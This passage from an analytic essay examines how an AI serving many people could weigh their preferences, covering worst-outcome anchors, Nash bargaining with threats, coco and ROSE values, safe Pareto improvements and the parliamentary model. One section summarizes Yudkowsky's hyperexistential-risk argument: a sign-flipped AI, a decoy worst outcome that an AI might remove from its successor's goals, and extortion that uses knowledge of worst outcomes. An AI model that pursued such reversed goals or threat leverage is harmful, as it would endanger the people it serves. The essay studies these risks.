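| 1,000, 9,000 | 8.9 to 1 | 8.8 to 1 |
| 10,000, 90,000 | 9.0 to 1 | 9.0 to 1 |

With the status quo as zero, doubling what Ana could gain halves her weight. In the last row, the same doubling makes no visible difference. What Ana and Ben want from ordinary life no longer visibly affects their weights, yet the AI uses these weights for everything it decides for them, including where to put a bus stop.

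A powerful AI could also make the best outcomes much better. If G grew as fast as T, G would still matter. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by Carl Shulman that assumes intense pleasure and suffering are symmetrical, so an AI could produce either equally well. But the weights depend on which gambles people would accept, and many people would not treat the two as symmetrical. Sotala and Gloor also describe the common intuition that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. For someone who holds this view strictly, no finite T is large enough.

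The deeper zero multiplies a person's weight by G/(T + G). This fraction is also the largest risk of their worst outcome that they would accept for a chance at their best, rather than keep the status quo. People who are more cautious about what a powerful AI might do to them therefore get less influence over what it does. Somebody who would accept a 50% risk of their worst outcome keeps half their weight, while somebody who would accept only 1% keeps a hundredth.

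Now suppose the AI in Ana and Ben's case becomes able to cause a new horror, worth −90 to Ana and −9,990 to Ben. All their other utilities stay the same. Ana would accept a 10% risk of this horror and Ben a 0.1% risk, so the weights are 100 to 1. X still beats Y, now by 1.9993 to 1.94.

The bigger change is how much the rule would harm Ben to benefit Ana. Suppose X is unavailable, but another plan gives Ana her best outcome and leaves Ben at −580. It scores 1 for Ana and 0.941 for Ben, so it beats Y by 1.941 to 1.94. The old worst case was worth −90 to Ben. The rule would now put him far below that to give Ana 10 instead of 4, because the AI can now do something even worse to him.

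### The Nash product loses its curve

Switching to the Nash solution doesn't help. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of the factors' logarithms. If a person gets g above the status quo, their gain over the horror is T + g. When T is much larger than g,

log(T + g) ≈ log T + g/T.

The term log T is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rest is a weighted sum of ordinary gains, in which each person's weight is 1/T.

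The Nash solution normally favors even division because the logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the first few units someone gets count for much more than later ones. If the zero is very far away, everyone is already on the flat part, where the curve is almost a straight line.

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example of a divided charity budget, James is torn between a view on which he should help poor people and one on which he should help animals. Suppose he finds the views equally likely, and on each view the whole budget does 10 units of good if spent on the favored cause and none if spent on the other. With the zero at no good done, the Nash solution splits the budget equally. Now suppose the zero is a horror 1,000 units below no good done on the first view and 1,010 below on the second. The Nash solution then gives the entire budget to poor people. If both depths were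 1,000, it would still split the budget equally, but the product for an even split would be only 0.0025% higher than for giving everything to one cause.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unimpressed by this preference for splitting, since a coin toss for the whole budget satisfies the Nash solution equally well. But for people dividing up a future, one of the solution's main attractions was that nobody who could gain would be left with nothing. If the zero point is set at a far worse outcome, that guarantee only means that everyone does better than in that outcome.

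The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still requires larger concessions from people whose worst outcomes are worse. With the new horror set as the zero point, it gives X a probability of 98.8%. On average, Ana ends up 0.07 below her best outcome and Ben 6.92 below his, a ratio of 1 to 100.

### Searching for everyone's worst outcome

To use the worst outcome as the anchor, the AI has to find out how bad each person's worst outcome is. According to *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, the length of a person's scale is the amount of utility they would give up to take control away from their "nemesis", an agent that wants the opposite of everything the person wants. The AI therefore has to work out the best plan that the nemesis of each person it serves could follow.

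Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, gives a reason to avoid such designs. He calls a catastrophe hyperexistential if it is worse than everyone dying quickly. If an AI contains a complete description of what people value, V, and maximizes it, a single sign error would make it maximize −V instead. Most other mistakes would be less terrible, because an AI with an arbitrary goal would probably kill everyone. An AI needs to know what people find worst to bring it about, and an extortionist could use the same knowledge to choose a threat.

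Designers could try to protect the AI with a decoy, though Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to work. They would make the AI regard some harmless event as the worst possible outcome, such as somebody writing a particular code on a piece of paper. If its goals were reversed, it would then fill the universe with pieces of paper. But the AI could see that the event is likely only because its own goals include it, and would have a reason to leave it out when designing its successor. A decoy that sometimes happens anyway might avoid this problem, but the AI would have to care about it just enough to prevent it with little effort, without neglecting everything else.

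He prefers that early systems never learn the difference between death and worse fates. The people who label examples for the AI could give both the same label. Such an AI could not use the worst-outcome anchor, because it could not tell an outcome worth −90 to Ben from one worth −9,990.

On Arbital, which hosted the essay, one reader couldn't see how to learn what people value without learning just as much about what they disvalue, because we discover both through comparisons. Another pointed out that the AI wouldn't care which it chose if it had to pick between a catastrophe that kills everyone and a worse one, and that it wouldn't help someone severely ill who begged to die.

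The first difficulty affects every anchor. Any AI that maximizes the sum of people's full utilities has most of the information needed to find their worst outcomes. But if the zero is the status quo or no agreement, the AI doesn't have to search for those outcomes to set the weights. The worst-outcome anchor also requires more than a rough estimate. If the AI thought Ben's worst outcome was half as bad as it is, his weight would be almost twice as large.

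### Counting only the Pareto frontier

Several methods can keep the new horror from determining the weights. The table applies some of them to Ana and Ben once the AI can bring that horror about.

| Repair | Zero (Ana, Ben) | Weights, Ana to Ben | Normalized sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −90, −9,990 | 100 to 1 | X |
| Worst outcome on the Pareto frontier | 4, 3 | 7 to 6 | Tie |
| The same, after a sadist joins | 0, −9,990 | 1,000 to 1 | X |
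| Bar both horrors as unjust | −2, −8 | 1.5 to 1 | X |
| Assume that no utility is below −1,000 | −90, −1,000 | 10 to 1 | X |
| Fixed bad outcome, worth −40 to each | −40, −40 | 1 to 1 | Y |

Abdullah's problem was solved by taking each person's worst value from the Pareto frontier only. This also works for Ana and Ben, since both prefer X and Y to either horror, so neither horror is on the frontier. Ana's and Ben's weights would stay the same however much worse the AI's possible actions became.

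But the frontier depends on everyone's preferences, including cruel ones. Suppose Karl joins Ana and Ben. He doesn't care whether X or Y happens. He most wants the AI to put Ben through the new horror and leave Ana as she is now. Any other outcome would be worse for Karl, so this one is on the frontier, and Ben's zero falls to −9,990. Karl has no wish to hurt Ana, so her own horror stays off the frontier and her zero falls only to 0. The ratio of weights becomes 1,000 to 1, ten times as lopsided as with no repair.

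X then wins, so Karl doesn't get his wish. If a second person shared his taste, the result would be worse. Suppose both sadists have a utility of 10 for their favorite outcome and 0 for X and Y.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Each sadist | Total with two sadists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.9993 | 0 | 1.9993 |
| Y | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| The sadists' favorite | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The AI would carry out the horror. It might not if the worst feasible outcome were set as zero. If each sadist also had a horror of their own, valued at −90, X would score 0.9 with each of them and win by 3.80 to 2.90. The repair removes the sadists' fears from the scale but leaves Ben's in, so the sadists' wish for cruelty counts for more.

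Such a person very likely exists. Sotala and Gloor think that if an AI gave everyone alive a planet or galaxy and set no rules for what they did there, some people would almost certainly use it for widespread cruelty. They also report a more hopeful view, that people mostly cause suffering because it is convenient and would stop if kinder methods were easier. Even if this is true of almost everyone, a single exception puts the horror on the frontier. That person doesn't have to enjoy cruelty much, since only their ranking of outcomes matters. A fanatic who wants heretics punished would have the same effect.

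Karl's arrival also changes how much Ana's preferences count relative to Ben's, although neither has changed their mind. Börgers and Choo's main axiom rules this out by requiring the exchange rate between two people to depend only on those two people's preferences.

A rare sadist matters less if the lower anchor is an average instead of the worst value. Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* sets the anchor at the random-dictator point, the average result when one person chosen at random decides the outcome. If one person in a million shared Karl's wish, that person would lower Ben's anchor by only about 0.01.

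The drawback is that a person then gets more weight when others agree with them. Suppose nine people want one thing and a tenth wants another, and each values their favorite at 1 and the alternative at 0. Each of the nine gets 0.9 from the draw on average, so each has a distance of 0.1 and a weight of 10. The tenth gets 0.1 on average, and so has a distance of 0.9 and a weight of about 1.1. The nine therefore outweigh the tenth by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Armstrong noticed this double counting and found no fix that didn't cause other problems.

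### Barring outcomes and bounding utilities

If we bar unjust outcomes first and then set the scale by the worst values on the remaining frontier, Karl's favorite outcome is removed and the weights return to 7 to 6, restoring Ben's weight. The AI then could not bring about the horror, whoever wanted it. It must be able to recognize a violation, but it doesn't have to work out which violation would be worst.

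Somebody has to decide what counts as unjust, and the decision favors some people over others. Suppose one person dreads torture most and another dreads living among unbelievers. A list of human rights would bar torture but not religious freedom, so the first person's preferences would get more weight. Many people would welcome that result, but it depends on a moral judgment about the two fears.

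Such judgments also change over time. Sotala and Gloor recount that some people in Victorian London opposed anesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. If they had drawn up the list, they would have left the pain in. The worst thing just inside the line sets each person's weight, so moving the line slightly can change the weights considerably.

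Theorists often assume that utilities are bounded, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do for their bargaining model. But a bounded scale can still be enormously long. If the lower bound is −1,000, Ben's weight is still only a tenth of Ana's. If it were −50, the weights would be equal and Y would win.

A bound is a factual claim about which gambles people would accept. If Ben's utility really couldn't fall below −50, he would accept a risk of nearly 17% of the worst imaginable fate for the chance of his best outcome. If he wouldn't, the designers have replaced his preferences with milder ones. An AI that also used these milder preferences to compare plans would treat an outcome worth −50 to Ben and one worth −9,990 as equally bad.

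### Setting the scale one decision at a time

The AI could also set the worst case using only the options in the decision at hand. In a choice between two bus stops, the worst case would then be a badly placed stop. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows that any method of this kind can choose A over B, B over C and C over A when each pair is a separate decision.

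Scaling each decision separately can also miss good compromises. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to efforts against human extinction. She finds two moral theories equally likely. The first puts great weight on preventing extinction and only slightly favors killing one. The second is strongly against killing and only slightly favors helping the homeless. If we scale each decision from 0 to 1 separately, both end in a tie, because the scaling makes slight and strong preferences the same size. If we combine the decisions, letting two people die and giving the money to prevent extinction is nearly ideal under both theories.

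*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favors averaging over all the sets of options that the decision-maker might have faced, weighted by their prior probabilities. The new horror then adds little to the scale, but only if the chance that an AI will ever be able to bring it about is very small. Suppose that without this power the worst possible outcome is no agreement, which gives weights of 1.5 to 1. A 1% chance that the AI gains the power raises the ratio to about 9 to 1, and a 0.1% chance still raises it to 2.3 to 1. People would therefore have to agree on these probabilities before they could agree on anybody's weight.

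They would also have to decide whether the weights should change as facts become known. In a comment on Armstrong's post about drawing participants by lot, Wei Dai described someone who normalizes their moral views while unsure how many lives the universe can support. One of those views is total utilitarianism, which values every additional happy life. If the universe turns out to be larger than expected, the stakes for total utilitarianism grow while its weight stays fixed, so it determines almost every decision, and if the universe is smaller, it has almost no influence. Armstrong considered normalizing separately for each possible size, but then total utilitarianism gets less weight in large universes, where its stakes are higher. An AI whose powers are hard to predict raises the same problem. Weights fixed in advance may not suit its actual powers, and weights that adjust will change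 whenever it learns to do something new.

### A bad outcome that stays put

A fixed bad outcome, like the familiar misfortune that Ana and Ben might agree on, avoids this problem. If everyone's zero were an early and painless death, the AI could set the scale without looking for anything worse. It could still distinguish between fates worse than death by using Ben's full preferences when comparing plans. If death is worth −40 to both Ana and Ben, their weights are equal. The plan that leaves Ben at −580 then scores −10.8 on his scale, and Y easily beats it.

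This choice assumes that everybody's death should count as equally far below their best outcome. But people see death very differently. In a survey cited by Sotala and Gloor, most of the seriously ill hospital patients considered some conditions that people already live with, such as being unable to get out of bed, worse than death. Someone who expects to go to heaven might give death a utility of −5 and, with the same best outcome of 10, would have more than three times the weight of Ana or Ben. Since scores can again fall without limit, someone who regards a plan as sacrilege could outweigh hundreds of people who want it.

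A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed scaling moral theories so that one dollar is worth the same to each, which is close to Fleurbaey and Zuber's poverty-line scale. For theories that don't care about dollars, the commenter suggested using a small share of everything a person owns instead.

Terrible outcomes far from the reference point have little influence on such a scale, but small details near it can have a lot. As Armstrong objected, two nearly identical utility functions can assign very different values to one more dollar. The commenter found a further problem when the reference point is a theory's current spending. Suppose a theory assigns more value to the next dollar the less money it has. Making that dollar count the same for every theory then gives a theory with little money less weight, so it gets even less money and the next dollar becomes more valuable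 still, until the theory has nothing. A fixed reference point, such as the poverty line, prevents this spiral, but someone has to choose where to set it.

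## How a no-agreement anchor rewards the power to harm

So far, Ana's −2 and Ben's −8 for no agreement have been fixed. Nash could treat such figures as fixed in *The Bargaining Problem* because he assumed that neither person could affect the other's well-being without consent. But a union can strike, a government can impose sanctions, and Ana might be able to make Ben suffer if he refuses her terms. When the parties can choose what will happen if talks fail, theorists call the disagreement point a threat point. A rule that measures gains from that point rewards people for being able to harm each other.

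### Nash's game of threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cases of this kind. Each side first picks a threat, an action it must carry out if the talks fail, and the two sides then reveal their threats to each other. Each then states the least it will accept. If some outcome satisfies both demands, each side gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both carry out their threats. Many pairs of demands would be stable, so Nash supposes that the two sides are slightly unsure which outcomes are feasible. As that uncertainty shrinks, their demands approach the Nash solution measured from the threat point. A RAND Corporation paper with the same title, Nash (1950), had already derived a solution in two ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

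Both sides can foresee how their threats would affect the settlement, so they choose them for that effect. Suppose they have 10 to share, can divide it as they like, and value every unit equally. Without threats, failure to agree leaves both at 0, and each gets 5. Now suppose one side commits itself to an act that would leave it at −2 and the other side at −8 if they fail to agree. Those add up to −10, so an agreement is worth 20 more than failure. The Nash solution gives each side half of that gain. The threatening side ends up with −2 + 10 = 8 and the other with −8 + 10 = 2, and the threatening side doesn't have to carry out the act.

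In general, the threatening side gains half of the amount by which the harm to the other exceeds its own cost.

| Threats | Result if talks fail | Split of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| First side's act costs it 2 and the other 8 | −2, −8 | 8, 2 |
| First side's act costs it 2 and the other 2 | −2, −2 | 5, 5 |
| First side's act costs it 2 and the other 20 | −2, −20 | 14, −4 |
| As in the second row, and the other side's act costs it 1 and the first side 5 | −7, −9 | 6, 4 |

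In the fourth row, the second side receives nothing from the 10 and gives up another 4 to be left alone. In the last row, it makes a threat in return and recovers 2 of the 3 it would have lost. Everyone therefore has a reason to acquire weapons, including people who would prefer that there were none.

Any change in the threats that raises one side's final share lowers the other's. The two sides therefore compete in choosing threats, even though the negotiation as a whole can benefit both. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), Harsanyi notes that the best threats have maximin and minimax properties. A side that picks its best threat secures a certain share whatever the other threatens, and the other side can prevent it from getting more.

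Ana and Ben can't pay each other, but they can change the probability of X. Along the line between the two plans, Ben loses 7 points for every 6 that Ana gains. An act that makes a breakdown worse therefore helps Ana if it would hurt Ben more than 7/6 as much as her. Suppose that a breakdown would normally return both to the status quo, but Ana threatens an act that would put her at −2 and Ben at −8. The threat raises the probability of X under the Nash solution from 38% to 79%. If it would put Ben at −11 instead of −8, she would get X for certain.

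All this depends on commitment. Once the talks have failed, the first side would rather not give up 2 to hurt the other, and if everybody knows this, the threat is worthless. Harsanyi describes the games Nash had in mind as ones where players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015) argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal repeatedly and can sign contracts. In their earlier model, a negotiator can secure almost all of the share that Nash's theory assigns by imitating somebody stubborn who demands exactly that share in every round, accepts nothing less, and carries out the threat while waiting. The other side then suffers harm for as long as it holds out. An AI agent could make commitments even firmer if the other side could inspect its instructions.

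With more than two parties, groups can make threats together. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* lets every set of players choose a joint threat, and uses two axioms to derive a settlement closely related to the Shapley value. The Shapley value pays each person the average amount they add when they join a group that forms in random order. If a group's value depends on how well it would do in a conflict with everyone else, a person can add value just by making the group more dangerous.

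### When everyone can reach everyone else's worst outcome

People who hurt others usually lose something by it, and their targets can often defend themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben each control a powerful AI, and as the AIs improve, each person can push the other further from the status quo toward the horror without losing anything. In the table, Ana can push Ben as far along his scale as he can push her along hers.

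| How far each can push the other | Threat point (Ana, Ben) | Weights under the normalized sum, Ana to Ben | Nash: chance of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0, 0 | 1 to 1 | 38% |
| 5% | −0.5, −4.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 66% |
| 10% | −1, −9 | 1.7 to 1 | 94% |
| 50% | −5, −45 | 3.7 to 1 | 100% |
| 100% | −10, −90 | 5 to 1 | 100% |

In the last row, the threat point is the anti-utopia point, so the weights are the same as when the worst feasible outcome is set to zero. Ana and Ben could end up at this point even if carrying out a threat would normally hurt the person who made it. If Ben's threat would put Ana at −10 whatever she did, carrying out her own threat after a breakdown couldn't make her any worse off, and the same is true for Ben.

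So the two anchors coincide, although the arguments for them have almost nothing in common. The worst-outcome scale produces the weights that would emerge if everybody had threatened everybody else to the limit, even though its supporters wanted to ignore bargaining power. Only differences in vulnerability then matter. If each side in the division of 10 could make the other lose 1,000 without losing anything itself, they would still get 5 each. If the second side had 1,010 to lose, the first would get all 10.

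Supporters can reply that nobody threatens anyone under their scale, and that its weights come from treating people equally. This is a fair defence of their motives, but Ben's preferences still count for just as little. The scale also gives Ana this advantage when she has no means of hurting him, whereas in Nash's model she would first have to acquire them.

The no-agreement anchor coincides with the worst-outcome anchor only if each party can use enough of the AI's power without the other's consent. If a single AI acts only on instructions that both have approved, neither can threaten the other with it, and it stays idle if negotiation fails. The worst feasible outcome might still be the horror, because that depends on what the AI could do if instructed. Defenses also make the anchors differ. If Ben could protect himself from everything worse than −8, Ana could threaten him with nothing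 worse than that, but the worst-outcome anchor could still be −90 if some instruction approved by both would lower his defenses.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a related result (their Proposition 1) for two moral theories that prefer different options, when the only alternatives are those options and lotteries between them. If the disagreement point is the anti-utopia point, the Nash solution is the random-dictator lottery, in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the probability that it is right.

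Suppose two theories prefer different options, and each assigns 1 to its favorite and 0 to the other. If the first theory's favorite is chosen with probability q, the theories get expected values of q and 1 − q. When the theories are equally likely to be right, the product q(1 − q) is largest at q = 1/2. If the first theory has probability r of being right, the weighted product is q<sup>r</sup>(1 − q)<sup>1−r</sup>, which is largest at q = r. Someone who is 75% confident in the first theory would therefore choose its favorite with 75% probability.

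The worst outcome in this proposition is only the less-liked of the two options, which is why taking the zero from the Pareto frontier gave Ana and Ben a fair coin toss. The proposition does not cover the horror, because that is a third outcome that both like less than either plan.

Proposition 3 covers the other disagreement points. On a graph of Ana's and Ben's utilities, we can extend the line through X and Y until Ana gets only her disagreement utility at one end and Ben gets only his at the other. For two equally weighted parties, the Nash solution is the available point closest to the middle of this extended line. With no agreement as zero, the line extends beyond Y by the distance between the plans and beyond X by 1.57 times that distance, so its middle is 79% of the way from Y to X. With the horror as zero, it extends beyond Y by 2.3 times the distance and beyond X by 13.3 times.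 The middle is then far beyond X, so X is the Nash solution.

The Nash solution thus resembles a coin toss between two imaginary dictators, each free to push the other down to the threat point. When Ana's threat becomes worse for Ben, she would get more as dictator, so the solution moves in her favor. A good compromise can make the solution differ from the coin toss. Suppose a third option is worth 0.7 to each theory, on the scale where their favorites are worth 1, while the coin toss is worth only 0.5 to each. The Nash solution then selects the third option as long as each theory has at least a 30% chance of being right.

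### Should the power to threaten count?

In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used a theory of this kind to settle a dispute between neighbors. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet, in flats with thin walls, and both are free to play only at the same hour. Each would most like to play while the other is silent. But if they can't agree, Matthew would rather they both played than neither did, and Luke would rather have silence. A breakdown is therefore worse for Luke. Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew 27 evenings out of every 43 and Luke the other 16.

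John Rawls objected that distributing things according to threat advantage is hardly a principle of fairness. He changed the example so that Matthew plays jazz drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays, while Luke plays violin sonatas. The same method would then let Matthew drum as often as he liked, though he has done nothing to deserve more evenings and only minds noise less. Rawls thought the theory correctly described who could hold out longer, but needed a starting point that people could accept on moral grounds.

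David Gauthier, who wanted to derive morality from rational bargaining, tried in 1986 to remove the effects of coercion from the starting point. Under a condition he adapted from John Locke, people may not improve their own position through interactions that leave someone else worse off than he or she would have been without them. If Ana walks past while Ben is drowning, she meets this condition, because he would have been no better off without her. But if she pushed him in, she has made him worse off, and she can't demand payment for pulling him out.

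With 10 to share, removing the threat moves the zero point back to 0 for both sides, and each gets 5. The calculation is harder if a breakdown has several causes. Suppose that without an agreement Ana would lose 2 and Ben would lose 8, and that Ana's sabotage accounts for 1 of her loss and 6 of his. Without the sabotage, no agreement is worth −1 to her and −2 to him. The normalized sum then switches to Y, and the Nash solution gives X a probability of 44% instead of 79%. To get these numbers, somebody has to work out what would have happened to Ben if Ana had not been there. This is hard to do for people who share an economy, and harder still for a parent and child.

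The economist James Buchanan defended a starting point that reflects each side's actual power. In the anarchy he imagined, people put effort into taking and guarding goods until more effort would gain them nothing. They can all benefit from a contract to disarm, but anyone who would do better in renewed conflict than under the contract has no reason to keep it. For example, a side that could force a split of 8 and 2 but signs a contract for 5 and 5 will want to renegotiate.

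Gauthier answered with a fable in which masters free their slaves in return for a promise of continued service. Both gain, because the masters no longer have to pay for whips and guards and the slaves are no longer whipped. But once the threat of whipping is gone, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving, which illustrates how a bargain that depends on coercion may fail when the coercion ends.

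Buchanan's argument is strongest where the power to harm remains after signing, and Gauthier's where the agreement takes it away. A powerful AI that enforced the agreement would weaken both arguments, because the stronger party couldn't reopen the talks and the weaker one couldn't stop serving, so an unfair contract would hold as well as a fair one. Power would still matter before the agreement, because the AI could enforce nothing until the parties with enough power to block it had agreed. But this only shows that those parties need a reason to sign. A floor at their real fallback would provide one, and the division above that floor could still start from somewhere else.

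### Putting a price on threats

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes a single solution, the cooperative–competitive (coco) value, for games in which the players can pay each other. In one example, two vendors sell hot dogs in a beach town with 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place.

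| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| First vendor at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Any such game splits into two parts. In the team game, both players get the average of their payoffs. In the contest, one player gains half the difference between their payoffs and the other loses the same amount. The vendors can earn at most $680 together, so the team game is worth $340 to each. In the contest, both choose the beach, and the first vendor gains half of $300 − $100, or $100. The coco value is therefore $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second. The first takes the beach, the second takes the airport, and the first pays the second $160.

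Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that all the major theories of bargaining with chosen threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, lead to the coco value when two fully informed players can make side payments. In the division of 10, it gives the same 8 and 2 as before. The coco value therefore rewards threats and does nothing to discourage them. According to Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, if a player has an option they don't care about but the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, the player with the option gets $500.

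Diffractor traces the problem to an axiom that a player never loses by gaining an option. The Kalais find it natural for an arbitrator to reward players for revealing their options, since this helps achieve the largest total. But purely harmful options never raise the total. Diffractor also argues against the axiom with the game of Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If your car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. If you gain a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that you sometimes swerve too.

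His first alternative sets the fallback at an equilibrium between self-interested players. One side could give up 2 to harm the other by 8, but it has no selfish reason to, so the split returns to 5 and 5. But if there are several equilibria, the players would have to agree on one. A commenter suggested basing the fallback on what actually happens when talks fail. The commenter acknowledged that nobody observes a conflict the parties avoided, and proposed looking at cases where bargaining does break down.

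### Paying only for self-interested alternatives

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. For two players, it averages two imaginary negotiations, one with each player moving first. The first mover picks an action, assuming that the other will respond selfishly unless paid to do something that earns the two more in total. The second mover then guarantees the first mover the resulting income, proposes the best joint plan, and keeps the rest.

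If the first vendor moves first, he takes the beach. The second vendor would earn $100 by joining him, so he pays her $20 to go to the airport, which leaves him with $580 and her with $100. If she moves first, she takes the beach. He would earn $300 by joining her, so she pays him $60 to stay at the airport and keeps $140. He then proposes that they swap places, guarantees her the same $140, and keeps $540. Averaged over the two orders, he gets $560 and she gets $120.

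Suppose she acquires a device that can spoil $300 of his stock at no cost to her.

| Her device | Coco value (first vendor, second vendor) | ROSE value (first vendor, second vendor) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $440, $240 | $560, $120 |
| Can spoil his stock wherever he goes | $290, $390 | $560, $120 |
| Can spoil his stock only if he comes to the beach | $360, $320 | $530, $150 |

The device in the second row adds $150 to her coco value and nothing to her ROSE value. Using it would reduce both what he could earn on his own and the total available by $300 each, so she couldn't extract any more from him. The device in the third row does raise her ROSE value. It makes his selfish response worse for him without harming the response she wants, so she no longer has to pay him to stay away from the beach. Diffractor therefore describes the ROSE value as resistant to threats rather than immune to them.

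ROSE still has a baseline, which is what each player would do out of self-interest, and that can include theft. If a burglar can take gold that he values at $1,000 and the owner can only pay him to stay away, the owner has to pay $1,000. A commenter complained about the opposite case, in which a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away gets about one cent for it. Neither result depends on who is entitled to the gold or the bread.

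When Ana and Ben can't make payments, the corresponding rule leads to a coin toss between X and Y. Making the horror worse wouldn't change that, because a fallback affects the result under this rule only when it limits what somebody can demand. If Ben could get 5 without a deal, for example, he would refuse X, and the result would move toward Y.

Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, make a similar separation for groups. They still maximize a product of gains over the disagreement point, but what a group could obtain by leaving only restricts which agreements are possible and doesn't move the zero. If we treated Ana's threat to put Ben at −8 as such a restriction, it would have no effect, since Ben prefers both plans to −8. But we would still need another disagreement point from which to measure the gains.

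### Boundaries and safer threats

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, suggested in 2022 that boundaries could help to set the fallback. Examples of boundaries include a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a yard and a country's border. If two parties fail to agree, each keeps control of what lies within its own boundary and neither crosses the other's. Ana may refuse to work with Ben, but that doesn't entitle her to break into his house. If two sides have 10 to share and the harmful act would cross the other side's boundary, this fallback rules out the act and each side gets 5.

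It is often easier to recognize a boundary than to work out a whole future without an agreement, and people already rely on boundaries. They work less well when harm doesn't clearly cross one. A factory upstream may ruin a farmer's water without anyone stepping on the farm, and a company may destroy a rival's business by offering a better product. Boundaries also protect the existing distribution of property, including land that somebody's ancestors took by force. For a powerful AI, much of what is at stake, such as the resources of other star systems, lies within nobody's boundary yet. The parties would have to divide it before they could say what respecting each other's share meant.

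Safe Pareto improvements make failed negotiations less destructive without changing either side's bargaining position. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2021 for people who negotiate through representatives, which could be AI systems. Even without knowing how their representatives will play, the people can sometimes give them new instructions that are sure to be at least as good for both sides as the original ones.

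Suppose the representatives usually settle on 8 and 2, but one negotiation in ten fails and the first side carries out its threat, so that it loses 2 and the second side loses 8. On average, the sides get 7 and 1. They could instead have the representatives bargain as before but replace the harmful act with a harmless token, such as destroying play money. Each representative has to treat the token as though it caused the same loss as the real act. If failures remain as frequent and really leave both sides at 0, the averages rise to 7.2 and 1.8. A threatener who wanted the harm for its own sake could lose from the change.

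The second side still gets only 2 when the talks succeed. If its representative stopped fearing the token, the first side would have a reason to go back to the real threat. Both sides must therefore be able to verify the new instructions and trust that nobody has become more willing to threaten because the consequences are milder. The baseline is how the representatives would have bargained without the new instructions, including every advantage one side would have gained from its power to harm.

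## The random-dictator fallback in proposals for an AI that serves everyone

Under the random-dictator fallback, if talks fail, a participant chosen by lot decides everything. Nobody can improve their position by building weapons or saving up for a long strike, because everyone has the same chance of being chosen. A well-known proposal for an AI that serves all of humanity came to rely on this fallback, which philosophers had designed for a different purpose.

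### A parliament of moral theories

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, asks how someone should act who doesn't know which moral theory is right. He suggests imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Under ordinary majority voting, the delegates of a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore all the others. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery settles each vote, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so the person doesn't risk an unlucky draw.

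*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes an example in which someone assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism. This person might live mostly selfishly but donate some income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their main example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also count vertebrates such as pigs, 10 count all animals including clams, and 20 represent a rule against eating pork. The last three groups all want to keep votes away from the pie, and the group of 10 also wants to keep them away from the clams. Few delegates would choose the curry first, but none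 strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on it.

The imaginary lottery is proposed for two reasons. It resists the tyranny of the majority, since even a small group's votes have some chance of winning. It also gives delegates a reason to look for compromises, because each wants to be sure the final lottery contains no ballot they would hate to see drawn.

The lottery helps a minority only if the two sides have something to trade. A commenter on the Polymath post imagines a single choice between A and B. Under one theory, A is vastly worse than B, while under a slightly more probable theory, A is very slightly better. With no third option and no other decisions to trade, A gets the most votes and wins.

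Another commenter pointed out that this model already contains a disagreement point. If no delegates make a deal, each votes for their own theory's favorite option, and the lottery picks one of these votes. The commenter couldn't see how to justify measuring gains from anywhere else. Newberry and Ord distinguish their method from "random dictator" voting because their delegates bargain first, so the winning ballot may be for a compromise. But the delegates still expect a random dictator if bargaining fails, and that expectation determines which compromises they will accept.

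### From moral theories to billions of people

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes Yudkowsky's proposal, usually called CEV, for what to do with an extremely advanced AI. The AI would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and understood themselves better. For example, if a friend asks for orange juice and you find only lemonade, you might bring the lemonade because your friend would have asked for it had they known. The AI would reason this way about everyone alive. It would act where people's improved wishes mostly agree, such as on preventing human extinction, and stay out of matters like pizza toppings. Yudkowsky considers the proposal far too difficult for anyone's first powerful AI.

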